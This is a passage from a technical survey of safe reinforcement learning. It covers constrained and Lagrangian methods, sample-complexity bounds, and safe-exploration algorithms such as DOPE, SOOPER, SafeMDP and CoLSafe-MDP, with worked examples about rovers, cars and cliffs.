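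| 1 | 0 | 100 | Reckless | +28 |
| 2 | 28 | 72 | Reckless | +28 |
| 3 | 56 | 44 | Reckless | +28 |
| 4 | 84 | 16 | Careful | −7 |
| 5 | 77 | 23 | Careful | −7 |
| 6 | 70 | 30 | Careful | −7 |
| 7 | 63 | 37 | Careful | −7 |
| 8 | 56 | 44 | Reckless | +28 |

The violations come first because λ starts at zero and rises only after the algorithm has measured too much cost. With a step size of 3.5, the car would drive recklessly for the first 22 hours. Starting λ above 60 would prevent the early collisions, but the designer would need to know the right penalty already, and it would not prevent later collisions. If λ started at 100, it would drop by 7 after each careful hour, and the car would become reckless in the seventh hour.

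From hour 3 on, the pattern repeats every five hours, with one reckless hour and four careful ones. The average is exactly 0.2 collisions an hour, though no single hour's policy has that expected cost.

### Constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym

In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimization, which is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update instead of waiting for a penalty on cost to rise. The algorithm uses data from the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies. It then chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. The new policy has to stay close to the old one because the estimates become less accurate as the two policies differ more. If the current policy already exceeds the limit, the update focuses on reducing cost.

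An update can still exceed the limit. If the limit is 25 and the current policy's cost is 23, the algorithm may choose a policy with an estimated cost of 25 but a true cost of 26. Smaller steps reduce this error but slow learning. If training starts from a random policy, that policy may exceed the limit before the first update.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of environments where simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Contact with a hazard adds cost. Algorithms that ignored cost earned the most reward and had the highest costs. Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms earned less reward and ended training with costs close to the limit. Constrained policy optimization exceeded the limit in most environments, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors.

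Later papers describe the method differently. Wendl and colleagues group it with methods designed to keep every policy feasible during optimisation, which often don't address how to collect informative data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists it among those that ensure safety only at convergence and may violate constraints during learning. Both descriptions fit, since an algorithm designed to keep every policy feasible can still produce one that violates the constraints.

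### What it costs to measure an average

An agent with no model of the danger can learn an expected cost only by incurring it. Suppose it falls on 10% of its crossings and wants to estimate that probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 138 crossings

and so about 14 falls. If the true probability is 1% and the agent wants to know it to within half a point, it needs about 1,520 crossings, with about 15 falls. For the same relative precision, a rarer danger takes many more crossings but roughly the same number of falls.

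Small samples also cause errors in the Lagrangian method. If each crossing has a 10% chance of a fall, a batch of ten crossings has a 35% chance of containing no falls. When that happens, the measured cost is zero and λ decreases, even if the policy's true expected cost is over the limit. To rule out a fall probability of 10% or more with 95% confidence, the agent would need 29 crossings in a row without a fall.

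### How much more data it takes to forbid small violations

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many samples an algorithm needs to find a good policy when it can simulate any action in any state. In both settings they study, the returned policy must earn within ε of the best feasible reward. Under relaxed feasibility, it may also exceed the cost limit by up to ε, whereas under strict feasibility it may not exceed the limit.

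The amount of data needed for the strict goal depends on the Slater constant ζ, which is the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy (d − C_min in the coin-toss formula). With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

| Goal | Samples |
|---|---|
| Relaxed | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Strict | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

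The figure for the relaxed goal is the same as for a problem with no constraint. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for the strict goal, so no algorithm can do substantially better on it in the worst case.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, obtained the corresponding figures for an agent that learns by running episodes of H steps. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed goal and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one, or (H/ζ)² times as many. In a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.5 and ζ = 2, that is 320,000 episodes for the relaxed goal and 8 million for the strict one, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

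The factor (H/ζ)² comes from the safety margin the algorithm needs. To be sure of meeting the limit d, it aims for d − Δ, where Δ covers its estimation error. Lowering the limit by Δ reduces the achievable reward by about λ*Δ, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. No policy's reward plus λ* times its unused budget can exceed the best reward within the limit. The safest policy leaves ζ unused, so λ*ζ is at most the difference between the two policies' rewards. If each step earns between 0 and 1, that difference is at most H, and so λ* ≤ H/ζ. To lose no more than ε of reward, the algorithm must therefore keep Δ to about εζ/H. This means estimating costs to within about εζ/H rather than ε, and since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, it needs (H/ζ)² times as much data.

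"Strict" describes only the policy that the algorithm returns. In Vaswani and colleagues' work, the dangerous actions happen in a simulator. Liu and colleagues' agent acts in the real environment, but it underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration, so its policies can exceed the limit during training. Their measure of total violation sums C(πₖ) − d over all episodes k before setting any negative total to zero, so a very safe episode can offset an unsafe one.

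### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

This cancellation is the subject of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), by Müller, Alatur and colleagues. They compare two ways to total the violations over K episodes:

- with cancellation: Σ (C(πₖ) − d)
- without cancellation: Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

In the driving example, the first total is 2 after both 100 and 1,000 hours, while the second grows from 17.6 to about 162. The Lagrangian method keeps the first total small because λ, as long as it doesn't hit zero, equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past excesses. If λ stays bounded, so does that sum, but the policy can still swing between too safe and too dangerous.

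Müller and colleagues showed such swings in simulation. They generated a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which high reward tended to conflict with the constraint. The ordinary Lagrangian method kept violating the limit for as long as they ran it. Changing its step size affected how often the cost swung above the limit, but not by how much.

Their remedy adds two terms to the objective. One rewards randomness in the policy, so that a small change in λ shifts the agent's probabilities gradually instead of flipping its choice. The other pulls λ back a little at every update. With these additions, the swings died down in the simulation and the policy settled near the best feasible one.

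The proven guarantee is weak, however. The total violation without cancellation grows no faster than about K^0.93, so the average violation per episode goes to zero, but halving the bound on that average takes well over ten thousand times as many episodes. If the bound on the total grew as √K, four times as many would be enough. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues had already proved a √K rate without cancellation, but for a method that takes much more computation. In the 2024 paper's simulations, the algorithm did better than the bound suggests, with settings chosen by experiment instead of those from the theorem.

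Müller and colleagues argue that driving too cautiously in the next episode does not make up for a crash in this one. This is a good reason to reject cancellation, but it applies equally to the expected-cost constraint itself. Without the swings in the driving example, the car would settle on a policy with a one-in-five chance of a reckless hour. Every hour's policy would meet the limit, but the car would still collide just as often in the long run. A designer could, however, stop training at any point and have an acceptable policy, whereas with the swings, the last policy might be the reckless one.

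### Keeping every training episode within the limit

Even without cancellation, Müller and colleagues guarantee only that violations become rare. To keep every policy within the limit from the first episode, the agent needs prior knowledge, but an expected-cost constraint can require surprisingly little. Suppose the agent has a backup policy with a known expected cost C_b below the budget d, and knows that no episode can cost more than C_max. By the coin-toss argument, it can run any other policy with probability (d − C_b)/(C_max − C_b), and the backup policy otherwise. With a budget of 5, a backup cost of 1 and a maximum of 10, it could act completely at random in 44% of episodes. If the maximum were 10,000, the share would drop to one in 2,500. The share stays above zero for any finite maximum, so the agent could eventually discover anything that random behaviour can reach.

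This is a crude way to explore, because the agent treats everything unfamiliar as if it had the maximum cost. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses the data to distinguish low-cost deviations from high-cost ones. Its algorithm counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and estimates the rewards, costs and transitions, with an uncertainty that shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n trials. It is pessimistic about costs, so it adds the uncertainty to the estimated cost. Suppose an action has a measured cost of 0.2 and the uncertainty is exactly 1/√n. The algorithm then counts the cost as 0.7 after 4 trials and 0.3 after 100. With a budget of 3 and no other costs, a policy could use the action about four times per episode after 4 trials and ten times after 100.

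Pessimism alone would slow learning, because the agent would avoid unfamiliar actions and never learn about them. DOPE therefore also adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and plans with the most favourable transition model that fits the data. The cost penalty is large enough to cover the error this model introduces. Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the limit and the agent's total shortfall in reward grows only as √K.

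At first the uncertainty is so large that the planning problem may have no solution, and the agent follows the backup policy. The length of this phase grows as S²AH⁴/(d − C_b)², so a backup policy with a tenth of the margin d − C_b needs a hundred times as many episodes. In one test, which simulated media streaming, the state was the number of packets in a buffer that held up to 20, and the agent chose between a fast and a slow service. Each use of the fast service cost 1, the budget was 5 per ten-step episode, and the backup policy cost 1 per episode. For this test the formula gives about 550,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms, in which the agent only follows the backup policy, although the coin toss would already let it explore.

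Bura and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm without pessimism, learned fastest but violated the limit substantially. OptPess-LP, another earlier algorithm, was pessimistic about cost and optimistic only about reward. It never violated the limit but stayed with the backup policy for so long that it had hardly begun to improve. DOPE also had no violations, and it improved much sooner. DOPE keeps separate counts for every state and action, which is feasible with 21 buffer levels but not with a robot's continuous positions and speeds.

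### SOOPER: when to hand over to the backup policy

Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER is designed for continuous states and actions. To stay safe during an episode, the agent checks its proposed action at every step. It adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come if it takes that action now and follows the backup policy from then on. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

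Suppose the budget is 10, costs are not discounted, and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. Its best model predicts that an action would lead to a further cost of 2, but the agent knows this part of the environment poorly, so it adds 3 for uncertainty. The total is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, which exceeds the budget, so the backup policy takes over. In a later episode, the agent reaches the same situation with better data and adds only 1 for uncertainty. The total is now 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, so the agent may take the action. It can gather the missing data in similar situations, without taking the blocked action.

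The handover comes in time because each check allows for the backup policy having to take over at the next step. Suppose that one step earlier the agent had accumulated a cost of 5, and the predicted cost of its action plus the backup policy was 4.5. The action then added 1. On average, the backup policy can finish the episode by adding another 3.5, which brings the total to 9.5.

The predicted cost is an average, so a single episode can exceed it. A prediction of 3 could mean no further cost in nine cases out of ten and 30 in the tenth, which would bring that episode's total to 36, including the 6 already incurred. SOOPER does respond to bad luck within an episode, because cost already incurred reduces how much is allowed later, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty weight only between policy updates.

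The agent learns its own policy mostly in episodes simulated from its model, where it can try dangerous behaviour without harm. A simulated episode ends wherever the backup policy would take over in reality, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn from there. If the backup policy would earn 20 from that point and a bolder route within the budget would earn 35, the agent learns to take the bolder route and avoid the handover. Ending episodes this way also turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which standard learning algorithms can solve.

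The safety theorem covers all training episodes with high probability, but it needs strong assumptions:

- The random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs are smooth, with known limits on how fast they change.
- The true dynamics belong to a class of functions whose complexity has a known bound.
- The agent's uncertainty estimates are reliable, so the true dynamics always lie within the range it considers plausible.
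- The backup policy meets the budget in every model that is plausible at the start, and it remains cautious from every state, not only from the usual starting points.

The fourth assumption matters most. If the backup policy comes from a simulator whose error is larger than the designer believes, both the policy and the predictions about it may be wrong. In practice, Wendl and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. They found this estimate reliable in their tests, but it is not guaranteed to meet the fourth assumption.

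The experiments compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, with five repetitions each. Every method started from the same backup policy, trained under dynamics that differed from those of the test. One competitor, SAILR, also switches to a backup policy, and the other two were standard constrained learners, one of them Lagrangian. SOOPER's highest recorded cost stayed within the limit on all five tasks. Where other methods also met the limit, SOOPER's reward was as good or better. SOOPER also met the limit in two separate tests. In one, it learned to swing up a pole on a cart from three small greyscale images at a time, and in the other, it started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps. Unless the paper states otherwise, the costs are averages over 128 episodes. For an event that happens in 10% of episodes, the margin of error is then about 5 percentage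 points, so a small excess could have gone unnoticed.

### Two other ways to explore within a budget

*ActSafe* (2024), by Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues, also combines optimism about the unknown dynamics with pessimism about the constraint. Its algorithm is proven to stay safe during learning and to find a near-optimal policy in finite time. Unlike SOOPER, it begins with a phase in which the agent ignores reward, as Wendl and colleagues point out. Its optimality guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may perform very poorly while it learns. This may be acceptable for a robot in a laboratory, but less so for one that has to work during learning.

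*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* changes both the safety check and the exploration. The method randomly samples several possible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every one of them. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real environment, the policy is also safe there. The agent must collect a minimum amount of information in each episode, instead of receiving a bonus for uncertainty. This requirement has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted reward already collects enough, and exploration stops once no acceptable policy can meet it. The paper argues that the requirement is easier to set up than a bonus like SOOPER's, which can lead to too much or too little exploration if its weight is wrong. The designer still has to choose the minimum, however.

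The theorem can require an enormous number of samples to ensure that at least one is close to the truth. If a sampled model has a one-in-ten chance of being close in each dimension of the state, a three-dimensional state takes about 3,000 samples for 95% confidence, and a six-dimensional one about 3 million. The reduction in the budget also grows with the square of the episode's length, so long episodes require even closer samples. The paper describes its bound as conservative and reports that far fewer samples were enough in practice. Its version for complex tasks uses a set of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

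The guarantee on what this agent will find covers only policies that it can reach from its initial safe ones by gradual changes, with every policy along the way within a tightened cost limit. The agent may therefore never discover a better policy that is separated from the initial ones by unsafe policies. This restriction comes from using deterministic policies, not from the expected-cost constraint. An agent that can choose randomly between two feasible policies before each episode can move from one to the other by slowly raising the probability of the second, and every mixture along the way has an acceptable expected cost.

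In simulated tests on two balancing tasks, the sampling method stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model violated it in both tasks. On one of the tasks, swinging up a pendulum, the sampling method also reached a near-optimal policy sooner than ActSafe, which was run with either three or five episodes of pure exploration. ActSafe, SOOPER and the sampling method come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, who ran these comparisons themselves.

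The sampling method also learned to drive a remote-controlled race car around tyres, starting from recorded real-world drives. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. Over three repetitions, the method earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while the version that checked only an average had higher costs during training.

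## What may an agent try when every state it enters must be safe?

With an expected-cost limit, an agent may enter any state as long as it does so rarely enough. A strict state constraint removes that freedom. In the notation of the earlier rover example, the agent's state at every step t, during training as well as afterwards, must satisfy

g(sₜ) ≥ h

Since the agent doesn't know g in advance, it has to show that a state is safe before entering it, using only measurements from states it has already visited.

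### From choosing settings to moving between states

Methods for keeping every state safe grew out of a simpler problem in which the agent does not move between states. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses a setting, for instance on a device that stimulates a patient's spinal cord, and observes a noisy result. The agent looks for the best setting, but the result of every trial must stay above a safety threshold. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested setting with a margin of error, which is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt tries only settings whose predicted result stays above the threshold even at the low end of this margin. Sui and colleagues proved that it converges to the best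 setting it can reach through safe ones, which may not be the best safe setting overall.

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other. A rover has to drive across the ground in between, so a safe ledge is useless to it without a safe path there. The ledge is also a trap if no safe path leads away from it. Turchetta and colleagues built both requirements into their algorithm, SafeMDP. Given a set S of certified states, a new state s can join it if it meets three conditions:

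- **Safety:** some state s′ in S satisfies g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. This is the rover's earlier test, with d for the distance and an allowance ε for measurement error.
- **Reachability:** a single action leads from S to s.
- **Returnability:** a path leads from s back to S through states that meet the safety condition.

Adding a state may make others qualify, so the conditions are reapplied to the enlarged set until no more states qualify. The result, which SafeMDP provably covers, is the largest set that an agent with this knowledge can certify as safe, however long it explores.

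### A rich region that stays out of reach

Consider a row of numbered cells, one unit apart, with h = 0 and L = 1. The agent's measurements at cell 5 give a lower bound of 2.4 on the score there. The guaranteed score drops by 1 with each further cell:

| Cell | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed score | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Cells 6 and 7 pass the safety test, but cell 8 doesn't. The agent can enter cell 6 after this update and cell 7 after the next, because each update extends the reachable area by one action. If measurements at cell 7 then give a lower bound of 1.2, cell 8 has a guaranteed score of 0.2 and can join the safe set too.

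Suppose cells 9 to 11 are unsafe and everything from cell 12 on is safe and full of reward. The true score at cell 9 is below 0, so the score at cell 8 must be below 1. To certify cell 9, the agent would need a lower bound of at least 1 at cell 8, which correct measurements can never give, so it stops at cell 8 and never reaches cell 12. Even a perfect map of the cells from 12 on would not help, because every path to them leads through unsafe cells.

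If each unsafe cell costs 1, a total cost budget of 3 per episode lets the agent cross the same strip. It would have to end the episode on the far side, since the way back costs another 3. If it learns pessimistically, it would also need some evidence before setting out that the strip is no more than three cells wide. A budget makes sense if a low score means worn wheels, but the strict constraint is the better choice if it means a fall.

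The agent can also stop short of cells that are safe. Suppose the true scores at cells 8 and 9 are 0.5 and 0.3. Even an exact measurement at cell 8 guarantees a score of only −0.5 at cell 9, so the agent never enters it. If the cells were a quarter as wide, the guaranteed score at the next cell would be 0.25, and the agent could continue. Turchetta and colleagues had a similar problem in their tests, where the map's resolution forced them to tune the Gaussian process by hand.

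### Testing the three conditions on Mars terrain

Those tests used a height map of a real area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold corresponded to 25. One corner contained a hill too steep to climb and another a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP with simpler explorers over 525 iterations, or until the first unsafe action:

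| Explorer | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No preference for cells that could enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No returnability | Quickly got stuck without a safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Drove into the crater and attempted an unsafe slope |
| Random | Attempted an unsafe slope after some exploration |

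So neither a safety threshold nor a way back was enough alone, but the results don't test the theorem. With a 5% permitted failure probability, its formula gives a confidence interval that extends more than 360 standard deviations to either side after 100 measurements. The experiment used a fixed multiple of about 1.4 standard deviations, and aimed for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. The five-degree margin below the rover's real limit may have contributed as much to its safety as the statistics.

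### When to stop looking for safe ground

SafeMDP identifies safe states but ignores reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second phase to account for reward. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified set and then looks for the best policy inside it. Once the set is fixed, the agent no longer has to consider uncertainty about safety, so the second phase is ordinary reinforcement learning restricted to the certified states.

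Exploring every cell that can be safely reached can waste a lot of time, so Wachi and Sui also devised a test for ending the first phase early. The agent plans as if certified cells earn the lowest reward consistent with its measurements and uncertified cells that might be safe earn the highest. If the plan still stays within the certified cells, the first phase ends. For example, if the agent can stay on a certified cell that earns at least 0.8 per step, and no uncertified cell could earn more than 0.7, certifying more cells would not increase its reward. If one uncertified cell could earn 0.95, the agent would keep expanding the certified set, unless that cell were so far away that discounting cancelled the gain.

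Wachi and Sui proved that SNO-MDP eventually earns close to the best reward available from the cells the agent can safely reach, with or without early stopping. In the row of cells, its policy could therefore count as near-optimal without ever collecting anything from cell 12. The early-stopping test is slow to trigger because it assumes that every cell that might be safe is safe. A more practical version weights each cell by its probability of being safe, but it has no proof of near-optimal reward. Both versions preserve the safety guarantee because they only decide when the agent stops expanding the safe region.

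### CoLSafe-MDP step by step

Computation with a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small onboard computer. CoLSafe-MDP, the algorithm by Murali and colleagues, keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a local average. It estimates a cell's score by averaging the measurements taken within a distance λ of that cell. It keeps running totals for every cell, so processing a new measurement takes the same small amount of work however many came before.

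The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. The designer supplies a safe seed, one or more cells known to be safe. The algorithm assumes only that their scores are at least h, so the seed certifies nothing around it until the agent has measured.
2. After each measurement, the algorithm updates the estimates nearby and puts a confidence interval around each. It keeps only the overlap with earlier intervals, so a certified cell never loses its status.
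3. It computes the pessimistic safe set, which is the certified safe set. A cell belongs to it if it passes the safety test using the lower end of an interval, and if the agent can reach it from the previous set and return.
4. It computes the optimistic safe set in the same way, using the upper ends. This set contains the cells that might still turn out to be safe.
5. It looks for boundary cells, which are certified cells with an action that leads to a cell in the optimistic set but not in the certified one. Among these it selects the cell with the widest interval. If there are no boundary cells, it selects the certified cell with the widest interval.
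6. The agent drives there by the shortest path inside the certified set, measuring safety and reward as it goes. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until every interval in the certified set is narrow enough.
7. The agent now pursues reward inside the certified set. It assumes that each cell earns the upper end of its reward interval, which draws it to cells that are either good or poorly known.

The width of the intervals determines how fast the set can grow. With n measurements within distance λ, all weighted equally, the true value lies within

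β = Lλ + σ · (√(1 + n) / n) · √(2 ln(2|S|√(1 + n) / δ))

of the estimate. Here σ describes the size of the measurement noise, |S| is the number of cells and δ is the permitted probability of failure over the whole run. The term Lλ allows for the difference between the cell and the places where the agent measured. With the settings from the first experiment (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 400 cells), β is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08, because more data can't remove Lλ.

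Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe cell in either phase. They also bound the length of the first phase by the product of the number of cells, the number of measurements each may need, and the longest trip between two cells. For the same grid and a target of β = 0.1, this bound is about 1.5 million steps. The final policy would then earn at most 0.2 less per step, on average, than the best safe policy. These are worst cases, and they note that every measurement also helps with neighbouring cells. However, the proof of the reward guarantee requires the best safe policy to lie inside the certified set, and they don't prove, as Turchetta and colleagues do, that this set eventually covers everything the agent can safely reach.

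Like the earlier methods in this line, CoLSafe-MDP requires the transitions and L to be known, but it doesn't need their additional, more technical limit on the complexity of the safety function.

### Results on a grid and on Mars terrain

Both experiments compared CoLSafe-MDP with a baseline, SNO-MDP with early stopping. On a 20 × 20 grid with random rewards and safety scores, neither algorithm entered an unsafe cell, and their best rewards were similar. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations but much less time. Its running time hardly changed between 50 and 300 iterations, while the baseline's rose steeply.

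The Mars experiment used a 40 × 40 grid from real terrain, in which a sixth of the cells were steeper than the 29-degree limit and therefore unsafe. The rewards were again random.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for the first phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
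| Time for the second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

Murali and colleagues conclude that their method, CoLSafe-MDP, finds nearly three times as many safe states as the baseline. But a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,330 would be safe, so their figure of 1,979 cannot be right for the grid they describe. The comparison also favours CoLSafe-MDP because the baseline's early stopping is meant to leave safe states unexplored when exploring them wouldn't improve the reward. The large difference in reward is stronger evidence, but it may partly reflect the baseline's settings, which Murali and colleagues had to choose because the published ones didn't reproduce the original results. The saving in time is the most convincing result, since it follows from how the two methods compute their estimates.

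It is also unclear whether the Mars terrain satisfied the assumption about L. The experiment kept L = 0.08 from the random grid and measured danger as the tangent of the slope. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, the assumption requires the ground to take at least seven cells to steepen from level to 29 degrees. Murali and colleagues give no evidence that it does. If it steepens faster, the theorem doesn't explain why there were no violations.

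### Coming back as a constraint in its own right

In these algorithms, returnability supplements a safety score. Four years before SafeMDP, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel had made it the whole constraint in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent starts from a home state, and someone may recall it at a random time. A policy is safe at level δ if

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

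Here δ is the required probability of success, so a higher value is stricter. The rule forbids some behaviour that never enters a dangerous state. In one of the paper's examples, a skier avoids a slope that ends in a valley without a lift. The valley contains nothing harmful, so it would not appear on a list of unsafe states.

If the return had to be certain, a designer could add the valley and every other trap to the list of forbidden states. With δ below 1, no list is enough, because the risk can depend on how often the agent visits a state. Suppose each pass along a ledge carries a 2% chance of sliding into a ravine with no way out. If the recall comes at a fixed time and δ = 0.8, the agent may pass 11 times, which leaves an 80.1% chance of getting home, but not 12 times, which leaves 78.5%. A list can't set this limit, because it must either forbid the ledge entirely or allow any number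 of passes.

The probability also has to reflect what the agent doesn't know about its environment. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. In a model that averages the two cases, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. In reality, if the first attempt fails, so will all the others, and the chance of getting home is 50%. Knowing that a way home exists isn't enough either if the agent can't tell which of two paths leads home and the wrong one is a trap.

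Such uncertainty makes the constraint very hard to check. Moldovan and Abbeel show that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a logical puzzle made of clauses that each contain three statements. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one statement in every clause true. They turn each clause into a stage on the agent's way home. Each stage has three rooms, one for each statement, and a room's exit is open only if its statement is true. The agent considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Their theorem is about whether any safe policy exists, but in this construction the agent could stay at home, so the proof instead shows that it is hard to check whether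 a given policy is safe.

To avoid this difficulty, Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter constraint that is easier to compute. It replaces the many possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain about a transition. In one of their grid worlds, a move had a 20% chance of leaving the agent without a way back, but their method overestimated this risk as 40%. It would therefore reject the move at δ = 0.7, although the true probability of return is 0.8.

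### How much exploration returnability allows

In the grid worlds, each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of adjacent squares. In randomly generated worlds, agents with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than agents without it. The unconstrained agents kept dropping into places they couldn't climb out of, which ended their exploration.

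A larger simulation covered two square kilometres of Mars in 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, and it explored for 15,000 steps. The measure of success was the reduction in entropy, which expresses how much less uncertain the rover's height map had become:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
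| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the strictest of the three safety levels more than doubled what it learned. Looser levels led to far more exploration, but a level of 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance of losing the rover. A level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. A rover that computed its chance of return from the average environment did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at 0.98, which confirms that the problem with the door matters in practice. The proper constraint increased planning time from 1.6 to 5.9 seconds per step at 0.98.

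Returnability can also forbid harmless exploration. The rule would keep the agent out of the valley that has no lift, even if the agent could work there safely forever. A weaker requirement is that the agent can always stay safe somewhere, even if it cannot return.

### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, adopt this weaker requirement and reverse what the agent knows. Their agent can tell which states are unsafe but knows only roughly where its actions lead. For each action in each state, its uncertain model gives a set of possible next states that includes the true one.

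The agent may act only within a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs. Every state in the zone is safe, and every possible next state has an action in the zone, so the agent never runs out of safe actions. The name is similar to "feasible policies", but the zone depends on what the agent knows and plays the role of the certified safe set.

Take a robot on a row of cells with a cliff at cell 10. The robot can always stand still. In truth, "move right" takes it one cell to the right, but its model allows for an error of two cells either way:

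| Action | Possible next cells at the start | After one move from cell 6 to cell 7, with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move right from cell 6 | 5 to 9 | 7 |
| Move right from cell 7 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 8 |

At first the robot may not move right from cell 7, because it might land on the cliff at cell 10. It may move right from cell 6, and doing so takes it to cell 7. L limits how much the result of an action can differ between neighbouring cells, so with L = 1, moving right from cell 7 must take the robot to within one cell of cell 7. The move can't reach the cliff, so it joins the zone.

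This is why a better model enlarges the zone. The agent has to judge each action by its worst possible result, and a more accurate model leaves fewer bad results to consider. The zone in turn limits the data, because the agent can try only actions inside it. Yang and colleagues prove that once the zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if the agent rules out some possible result of an action outside it. To do that using only data from inside the zone, the agent needs an assumption like L.

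Yang and colleagues' method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), computes the largest zone for the current model, tries every action in that zone, uses the results to narrow the model everywhere, and then repeats. The zone never shrinks, and the model's uncertainty never grows. The method stops when the zone is the largest that the model supports and the model is the best that data from the zone can provide. They call this stopping point the equilibrium of safe exploration.

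The robot reaches it at the edge of the cliff. After moving from cell 7 to cell 8, it can certify the move from 8 to 9 in the same way. From cell 9, "move right" could lead to cell 8, 9 or 10, so that move stays outside the zone, and nothing the robot can safely try will change this. The robot loses nothing here, because the move does lead over the cliff. If its model allowed an error of two cells and the designer had set L = 3, it would have stopped at cell 7, because its first move, from 6 to 7, would not have ruled out any of the possible results of the next move, including going over the cliff.

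A safe region can also lie on the far side of an unsafe one, as cell 12 does in the earlier row. The agent might be able to show that actions there are safe, but it couldn't reach it. Yang and colleagues say that exploration would have to start again inside that safe region.

Turchetta and colleagues described the largest set of states that an agent can certify as safe when it knows its transitions but not the safety scores. Yang and colleagues later extended the idea to agents that don't know where their actions lead. Their claim to be the first to say how large a zone safe exploration can achieve is therefore too broad.

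### How the result depends on what the agent knew at the start

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three small simulated tasks, and no run violated the constraint. They compared the final zone with the largest one possible for an agent that knew the environment perfectly. In the first task, which resembles a block sliding on a frictionless track, the controller had to keep the block's position and speed within limits. Another task used a pendulum, and the third used a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle.

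| Task and settings | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|
| Block, L = 1.73 (the true value) | 100% |
| Block, L = 1.90 | 100% |
| Block, L = 2.00 | 1.08% |
| Block, no part of the environment known exactly at the start | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, larger part known at the start | 62.71% |
| Unicycle | 95.78% |

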